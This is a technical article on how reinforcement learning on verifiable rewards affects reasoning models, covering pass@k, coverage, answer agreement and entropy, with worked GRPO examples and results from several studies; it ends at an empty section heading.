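# How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards narrows the spread of reasoning models' answers

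## Repeated sampling, verified rewards and the measures of agreement

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the final answer with the known one or, for code, runs the solution against tests. Training then makes solutions that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. RLVR is one of the main methods used to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two early examples, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, made the method well known.

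After reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a model solves more problems on a single try. But several research groups have found that when each problem gets hundreds of tries, the model from before the training often solves as many problems or more, and the trained model's tries produce fewer different answers. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model is more confident about what the answer is, or whether the training only concentrated probability on fewer outputs. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments measuring different quantities, which are easy to confuse.

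A run here is one independently sampled response to a prompt, consisting of a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Runs during training are usually called rollouts. The base model is the model just before RLVR, and the trained model is the same model afterwards. A base model may already have had some fine-tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used purely pretrained base models for mathematics, but their base models for code and for problems with images had already had some fine-tuning.

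### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, a token l with score u_l has, at temperature t, the probability

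p(l) = exp(u_l / t) / Σ_m exp(u_m / t)

where the sum runs over all tokens m in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the distribution sharpens to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 it flattens to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero the top token takes everything, and practitioners call that limit greedy decoding.

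Most experiments also exclude the least probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2 gave incoherent text, which they attributed to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together make up a considerable share of the samples. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the third token in the example above would never be sampled.

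A single different token early in a response can change the rest, because every later token depends on it, and a reasoning model's response can be thousands of tokens long. Some variation remains in practice even under greedy decoding, which should remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that model APIs return varying text even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by decoding greedily under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9%, or just under three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared. The two most probable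 tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models, so a rounding error can swap their order.

How much a model's runs agree therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 when training their own models, and at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 when evaluating. The same model would give more varied answers at the training setting.

### One step of training

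RLVR trains a model to increase its average reward, where the reward r is 1 if the program accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Some set-ups add a reward for putting the answer in the expected format. Algorithms differ in how they use rewards to update the model. Most of the models in this literature were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

A GRPO step begins with a batch of prompts and several runs on each. In the controlled experiments of Yue and colleagues a batch had 128 prompts with 8 runs apiece, so 1,024 rollouts. The checking program then gives each run its 0 or 1. What counts for the update is how a run did relative to the other runs on the same prompt, which GRPO expresses as an advantage:

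A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of run i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If 2 of 8 runs are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong run about −0.58. If only 1 of 8 is right, that run gets +2.65. If 7 of 8 are right, each correct run gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. RLOO, a similar method, compares each run's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

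The last part of the step changes the model's parameters to make tokens more probable if their run had a positive advantage and less probable if it had a negative one. All tokens in a run share its advantage, so a muddled detour in a run that ended well is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO uses a method from an older algorithm, PPO, which stops rewarding further movement once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. Some training recipes also penalize drift from the base model, but Yue and colleagues left this penalty out of their main comparison.

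Nothing in the reward concerns variety. Two correct runs in the same group earn the same advantage whether they use one method or two.

### Counting successes: pass@k and coverage

The most common measure in this debate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs on a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@1 is ordinary single-run accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per run, and the runs are independent, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

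pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so experimenters have to estimate. Taking exactly k runs and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula is less noisy but biased: it comes out too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that nearly everyone now uses. Take n runs, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

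pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong runs, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. With 10 runs of which 1 is correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50, whereas plugging 0.1 into the simpler formula gives 0.41. The estimator needs independent draws from the model's output distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to a practice that breaks this condition, in which evaluators treat the test cases for one program as if they were separate attempts.

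Success rates on real benchmarks vary widely from problem to problem, which is what makes pass@k interesting. Chen and colleagues show three programming tasks that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per run. The formula above gives the middle task a pass@10 of about 0.84, while the hardest has a pass@100 of only 0.39. Sampling settings also matter. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because one success is enough and more varied runs make it more likely.

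Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large number of runs, and it must be reported together with that number. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, note that the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle every model can produce every correct answer. They therefore count a solution as accessible only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, which they base on the number of runs they can carry out. A trained model has "lost" a problem if its probability of solving it has fallen below such a threshold. A model may also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, which neither pass@k nor coverage can detect.

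### Comparing the runs with each other

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct run afterwards. Majority vote, or maj@k, doesn't require this. It takes k runs and returns the most common final answer. Formally, this is the answer a that maximizes Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the answer of run i and 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method and tested it with 40 runs per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with one greedy response to 74.4%.

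A vote can be correct even when most runs are wrong. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is spread over seven wrong answers at 0.1 each, a large enough vote will almost always be correct. If a single wrong answer has probability 0.4 instead, a large enough vote will almost always be wrong, although pass@k still climbs towards 1 as k grows.

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that their gains arose because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree in their final answer more than incorrect ones do. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the run. On GSM8K this gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned similar length-adjusted probabilities to all of its solutions. Their models were not trained with RLVR, which pushes runs towards each other and so could weaken the link between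 agreement and correctness. The hypothesis therefore needs to be tested on models trained with RLVR.

The agreement rate is the chance that two independent runs on the same prompt give the same final answer. If the distinct answers have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, then

agreement rate = Σ_j p_j²

because both runs give answer j with probability p_j times p_j. Take ten runs with three distinct answers, which occur five times, three times and twice. Squaring the observed shares gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is a little too high as an estimate, since it includes the pairing of each run with itself; among the pairs of different runs, 28 out of 90 match, or 0.31. The gap closes as the number of runs grows. No answer key enters the calculation, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an agreement rate of 1.

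Entropy is the other common way of measuring spread, and here the literature has two quantities under one name. Wu and colleagues define both. Answer-level entropy uses the same shares as the agreement rate:

answer-level entropy = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is 0 when all runs give the same answer, and it rises as there are more distinct answers and as their frequencies become more equal. For the ten runs above it is 1.03 with natural logarithms, about what 2.8 equally common answers would give. Wu and colleagues label all unfinished runs "no answer" and count them as the same answer. This is reasonable, but it can make the runs of a model that often runs out of space seem to agree more than they do.

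Token-level entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token while it writes. At position t of a run, with p_t(v) the probability of token v,

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

and the reported figure is the average of H_t over the positions in each run and then over runs. When researchers speak of entropy collapse, a sharp fall in output entropy during training, they usually mean this quantity.

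Token-level and answer-level entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and ProRL-1.5B, the same model after RLVR, 32 times each on every problem in five mathematics benchmarks. Average token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after training, while answer-level entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The trained model spread probability more widely over possible next tokens, but its final answers varied less. A claim that training has reduced "entropy" or "diversity" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure it refers to.

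### How the curves cross

Training can raise a model's pass@1 on a benchmark and lower its pass@100 only if it raises the success rate on at least one problem and lowers it on at least one other. On a single problem with success rate p per run, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p for any fixed k, so the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k. As *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes, pass@k on one problem adds no information to pass@1, and a benchmark's pass@k is an average of many such curves.

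In an example with invented numbers, the base model solves an easier problem with probability 0.30 per run and a harder one with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.80 and lowers the second to 0.0005.

| Runs (k) | Base: easier | Base: harder | Base: pass@k | Trained: easier | Trained: harder | Trained: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.0005 | 0.400 |
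| 6 | 0.882 | 0.114 | 0.498 | 1.000 | 0.0030 | 0.501 |
| 7 | 0.918 | 0.132 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.0035 | 0.502 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 0.560 |

On one run, the trained model scores 0.40 and the base model 0.16. The trained model's lead comes entirely from the easier problem, which it is practically certain to solve within six runs. After that, further runs help it only on the harder problem, and the base model overtakes it at the seventh run. By 256 runs, the base model has almost surely solved both problems, while the trained model scores about 0.56. The trained model can still solve the harder problem, but it would need about 1,386 runs for an even chance of a success, compared with 35 for the base model. An experiment that stopped at 256 runs would most likely record the harder problem as unsolved by the trained model.

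In the same example, the effect of training on agreement depends on the problem. On the easier problem, agreement must rise. Two runs of the trained model are both correct with probability 0.64, so they agree at least that often, whereas the base model's agreement rate could not exceed 0.58 even if all its wrong runs gave the same answer. On the harder problem, the success rates don't determine whether agreement rises or falls. The trained model's wrong runs might be spread over a hundred answers, or nearly all of them might give the same wrong answer, for an agreement rate of about 0.999.

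## The shared finding: better first answers, lower coverage, fewer distinct answers

The first published sign of this pattern appeared in February 2024, some months before OpenAI released o1. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Single-answer accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. When they sampled repeatedly from both versions at temperature 0.7, majority votes were more accurate after reinforcement learning, but pass@k was no higher. They concluded that the training seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its "fundamental capabilities".

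They thought their own recipe might be partly the cause. All the training questions came from the earlier fine-tuning stage, and all the rollouts came from plain nucleus sampling, so the model had little chance to find anything new. The reward came from a second model that scored each response, so the experiment wasn't quite RLVR as later papers use the term, although that model's training data did come from checking answers. The experiment also covered only one model and two benchmarks, so nobody could tell how general the result was.

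### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues took up that question in April 2025. For mathematics, they mostly used models that other groups had already published. These were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with the version the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with strong scores on AIME 2024. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to AIME, and ran each problem 128 times on most benchmarks and 1,024 times on the two smallest.

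A base model, which has only been pretrained, often answers a bare question with badly formatted or nonsensical text, so researchers usually put a few solved examples in the prompt. Yue and colleagues left the examples out and gave the base and RL-trained models the same prompt, because the examples might have improved the base model's reasoning. This probably lowered the base models' accuracy somewhat, so their lead at high k is harder to attribute to favourable prompting.

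The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points (roughly 24 problems) at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

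The success rates of individual problems changed in a way similar to the two-problem example above. After training, there were more Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time, more that it never solved, and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. There is a separate dispute about whether the base model reached its rare successes by sound reasoning.

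Code and images gave similar curves. For code, Yue and colleagues mainly compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR on 12,000 programming problems. They list results for a stretch of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, of which the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. For images, they trained a vision-language model on geometry problems and tested it on two visual mathematics benchmarks with the multiple-choice questions removed.

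They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-level set, and saved the model every 150 steps. The held-out problems in the table are 821 others from the same set.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
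| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised single-run accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised single-run accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. But on the training problems, single-run accuracy kept rising quickly to the end. Much of the later improvement therefore didn't carry over to new problems.

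Early training may not reduce coverage. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms in the same set-up, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. One of them, Reinforce++, also finished above it on the Omni-MATH problems. These differences are about a percentage point and could be noise, but they fit the table better than the idea that any amount of RLVR reduces coverage does.

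Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 86.5% over the first 120 steps, then to 79.7% by step 300. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, pass@256 stayed at 97.5% throughout.

### Problems gained and lost

The difference between two pass@k scores is a net figure, so a trained model could stop solving 50 problems and start solving 45 others with little change in its score. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted every problem by which of the two versions solved it at least once, with 1,024 to 8,192 runs per problem depending on the model and benchmark. Their benchmarks covered mathematics, science, code, logic and factual questions.

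| Trained model | Solved by both versions | Gained (trained model only) | Lost (base model only) | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

In every row, more problems became unsolvable after training than became solvable, but both groups are small compared with the problems that stayed solvable. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the problems its base model could solve, and AceReason-14B lost about 1%.

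Some of this movement is luck. If a problem has a success rate of about one in 8,192, two identical models will often differ on whether they solve it in 8,192 runs. Such luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 against 48. It could easily explain Phi-4's 23 against 16, since 39 coin tosses often split at least that unevenly.

The larger models lost less, but it's hard to say whether size was the reason. The training recipes differed from model to model, and the larger base models already solved nearly every problem on some benchmarks, which left less room for a visible change. Most of these base models had also been trained further after pretraining. The ones behind ProRL, AceReason and Skywork had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so the counts for those pairs show what RLVR changed after that training, whereas Yue and colleagues'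 main mathematics comparison started from models that had only been pretrained.

Coverage also fell outside reasoning problems. An earlier version of ProRL-1.5B lost 26 and gained 3 of the 433 questions that Wu and colleagues drew from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and its pass@2048 fell from 23.3% to 18.0%. Coverage rose on some puzzle tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection that the totals above leave out. ProRL's training had included Reasoning Gym data, so these gains came on familiar kinds of task. Wu and colleagues attribute some of them to the trained model learning the required answer format.

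### Training on worked solutions

A model can improve without losing coverage. In distillation, a smaller model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model with RLVR, outperformed it only at small k. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues likewise found in *RLVR vs. Distillation* that distillation can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, while RLVR often raises only pass@1. In their experiments, RLVR improved accuracy on the easier questions but lowered it on the hardest ones.

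A distilled model differs from an RLVR model in its training problems as well as in its method. Wu and colleagues removed that difference. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, and trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written solutions, and another with DAPO. On a single try the DAPO copy was as good or better on every benchmark for which they give the figures, with 85.0% against 78.2% on MATH500. At 256 tries it was mostly the other way round:

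| Benchmark (problems) | Base: pass@256 | Supervised fine-tuning: pass@256 | DAPO: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 (500) | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva (272) | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

Across all six benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. DAPO beat the base model on both AIME sets, but only by one problem on one and two on the other. Its coverage fell on all the larger benchmarks, which count for more.

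Wu and colleagues infer that the training objective itself causes the shrinkage. The experiment supports this only in part, because the two copies learned from different information. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on complete solutions, which can include steps it would almost never have written. With DAPO, it learns only from whether its own attempts were right. The shrinkage may therefore come less from how reinforcement learning redistributes probability than from the lack of new solutions from outside the model. In practice these two possible causes occur together, since RLVR in its usual form trains the model only on its own attempts.

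### How secure the crossing is

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) asked whether the data were good enough to show that the pass@k curves crossed at all. Until then, both sides of the debate had treated the crossing as a fact and argued about its meaning. Researchers had mostly judged whether the curves crossed by eye or from separate error bars at each k. But pass@30 and pass@31 come from the same runs on the same problems, so if one is too low by chance, the other almost certainly is too. One curve can therefore lie below the other over a range of k by chance.

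Yang's test computes the difference between the two models' pass@k on the same problems. It puts a 95% confidence band around the entire difference curve at once, allowing for chance variation from problem to problem. A crossing counts as established only if the band lies wholly above zero at some k and wholly below zero at some larger k.

Yang applied this to the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs that Yue and colleagues had used, with 128 runs on each of 1,000 problems. In all four, the base model visibly overtook the trained one at a k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter pair met the criterion, and only barely. It no longer did after a correction for the number of pairs tested. At k = 128 the trained Qwen models were about 2 points behind their base models, compared with 9 points on Minerva, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the benchmark.

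The crossings may still be real, because a loss of one or two points is hard to detect with 1,000 problems. In simulations of one ProRL comparison, Yang's one-sided test for any loss had a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size, and it would have needed about 8,000 problems for an 80% chance. Sampling more runs per problem helps much less than adding problems, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark.

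The limit on response length also affected the results. A run that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, and base models often write longer solutions than trained ones. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, another model trained with RLVR, Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, a visible but unproven one at 16,000, and an established one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, 30.6% of the base model's runs were cut short, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's, so the results understated how many problems the base model could solve.

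With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not trained on, the results were clearer:

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead over base at k = 128 (points) | Crossing established |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

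Yang also trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO under different settings and sampled up to 4,096 runs on each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. A version with supervised fine-tuning was ahead at every k, which agrees with the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

Other groups' results are also mixed. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 with up to 1,024 runs, and the base model gradually overtook its GRPO-trained version. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), however, found reinforcement learning ahead at every k from 8 to 128 in both mathematics and code. Its lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2 over that range, but on one version of LiveCodeBench it was still 5 points at k = 128. It is unclear whether the curves would cross at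 a larger k.

So the shrinking lead is better established than the crossing, though Yang's tests include an exception. SimpleRL-Zoo's 1.5-billion-parameter model increased its lead over its base model from 26 points at k = 1 to 38 at k = 128. But 78% of the base model's runs never ended, so that comparison mostly measures whether the model had learned to stop.

All of these pairs are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, including those in Yang's paper of September 2026. The comparison requires sampling from both the base model and the trained one, which outside researchers can do only if the developer has released both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on AIME 2024 for its much larger model. The model's runs evidently still differed enough for repeated sampling to help, but without the base model's pass@64, one can't tell whether training raised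 or lowered coverage.

Many of the most quoted numbers also come from very small benchmarks. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Wu and colleagues report that the base model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 with 8,192 runs and ProRL-1.5B only 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

### Fewer distinct answers

The number of distinct answers falls more uniformly than coverage does. Wu and colleagues measured four other pairs in the same way as ProRL-1.5B and its base model. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, with the base model's value first and the trained model's second.

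| Trained model | Single-run accuracy (%) | Answer-level entropy | Token-level entropy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
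| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer-level entropy fell in all five pairs. It fell most in DAPO-32B, from 1.61, which five equally common answers would give, to 0.61, which fewer than two would give. The true falls may be somewhat larger, because 32 runs miss many rare answers, and this lowers the measured entropy more for models with more rare answers. Entropy fell most in the pairs whose accuracy rose most, which suggests that at least part of the fall comes from more runs being right.

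Token-level entropy followed no such pattern, rising in ProRL and DAPO and falling in the AceReason and Skywork models. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same base model, but Skywork ended with lower token-level entropy and higher answer-level entropy. A model's uncertainty about its next word is therefore a poor guide to how many different answers it will give. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer or more elaborate reasoning might add points at which the text can branch. That would fit DAPO-32B, whose responses more than tripled in length, but ProRL's responses got shorter while its token-level entropy rose.

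Wu and colleagues counted all unfinished runs as one answer, which complicates the comparison a little because training changed how often such runs occurred. Yang's tests, which used the same length limit and some problems from the same benchmarks, give an idea of the rates. ProRL's base model left 7.8% of its runs unfinished, and ProRL left almost none. Skywork's trained model, however, left 7.6% unfinished, compared with 2.8% for its base model.

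The rule can raise or lower entropy. On an easy problem where all the finished runs agree, a few unfinished ones add a second "answer" and raise the entropy. On a hard problem with scattered answers, grouping the unfinished runs together lowers it. If the base model's rate was about 7.8% here too, the rule could have raised its average entropy by at most 0.27, less than half of ProRL's 0.64 drop. Skywork's entropy fell by only 0.21, and the grouping may account for a good part of that.

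## How rewarding correct answers concentrates a model's output

A model could earn the full reward on every problem and still use all the correct methods it used before training. Whether it keeps them all depends on how training moves probability between outputs. The simplest case is an idealised form of RLVR whose result has an exact formula.

### The ideal solution with a KL penalty

The idealised form includes the penalty that some recipes place on drift from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing the complete output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

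Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best π, differentiate with respect to each π(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. The derivative is zero when

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

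where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. The multiplier is exp(1/β) for every correct output and 1 for every wrong one.

Suppose the base model has two correct paths to the answer, A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.10, and its wrong outputs make up the other 0.60. With β = 0.2, the multiplier for correct outputs is about 148. After rescaling, A has probability 0.7425, B has 0.2475 and the wrong outputs have 0.01. The success rate rises from 40% to 99%, but A is still three times as probable as B. The wrong outputs also keep their proportions to one another.

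This solution would raise the success rate on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time. Pass@k would rise at every k, so the two models' curves could never cross. The final answers would usually agree more, because A and B lead to the same answer. The ideal solution can therefore explain better first answers and much of the added agreement, but not lost coverage or lost methods.

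Real training differs from the ideal in at least two ways. It can't adjust the probability of each output separately, because all of a language model's outputs depend on the same parameters. Many experiments also leave out the penalty. Without it, a model earns the maximum reward whether it always uses A, always uses B or mixes the two. The updates made during training determine which of these models results.

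### Why the more probable path gains more

RLVR algorithms such as GRPO are forms of policy gradient, a method that changes the model in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. To see what one step does, treat A, B and the wrong outputs as three options in a softmax, each with its own score. If option i has probability q_i and reward r_i, and J is the current success rate, an exact step of size 1 changes its score by

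q_i (r_i − J)

In the example J is 0.40, which gives:

| Output | Probability before | Reward minus J | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (correct) | 0.300 | +0.60 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Path B (correct) | 0.100 | +0.60 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| Wrong outputs | 0.600 | −0.40 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

Both correct paths gain probability. They earn the same reward, but A's score rises three times as much as B's because each path's increase is proportional to its current probability. The odds of A over B therefore rise from 3.0 to 3.4.

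The gap widens as training continues. The next table compares the ideal solution with many very small exact steps from the same starting point, at equal success rates.

| Success rate | Ideal solution: A | Ideal solution: B | Gradient steps: A | Gradient steps: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 99% | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.950 | 0.040 |

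Under the gradient steps, B's probability rises at first, returns to its starting value by the time the success rate reaches 90%, and has fallen by more than half by 99%. B declines even though it is always correct and never penalized. If the steps continued forever, A would end up with all the probability.

This result depends on the kind of gradient. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the score changes for two kinds. The ordinary policy gradient changes an option's score by its probability times its advantage, as above. A variant, the natural policy gradient, changes it by the advantage alone, so the scores of A and B would rise equally and their odds would stay at 3.0, as in the ideal solution. Most actual training runs use an optimizer called AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and matches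 neither formula exactly, so the example indicates the direction of the change but doesn't predict its size.

One measurement suggests that RLVR moderately reduces the variety of correct methods, at least in short training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,000 mathematics problems under six RLVR algorithms. They grouped the valid correct solutions by core strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over those groups. Each trained model's effective number was between 84% and 99.9% of its base model's. For comparison, the gradient steps in the table would leave 81% at a success rate of 90%.

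### What a group of eight runs leaves out

Computing an exact step requires the probability of every output, but training uses only a handful of sampled runs. In a group of eight runs, path B has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of not appearing, compared with 6% for path A.

If a group has three runs on path A, five wrong runs and none on B, the average reward is 0.375. When each run's advantage is its reward minus that average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.234, lowers the wrong outputs' score by the same amount and doesn't change B's. B's probability still rises slightly, to 0.105, because the wrong outputs become less likely. But the odds of A over B rise to 3.8, compared with 3.4 after the exact step.

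Other groups will contain more B than expected and push the odds the other way. With this simple update, the average over all possible groups points in the same direction as the exact step, so sampling alone doesn't bias training against B. But sampling does make the outcome depend on luck, and a path that becomes rare by bad luck has few chances to recover. At a probability of 1%, B would be missing from 92% of groups. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G runs contains a rewarded example of a route as 1 − (1 − qμ)^G, where q is the probability that the model takes the route and μ is the probability that it succeeds once on it. For rare routes this is about Gqμ, so a route with a tenth of the probability gets about a tenth of the reinforcement.

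### The covariance rule

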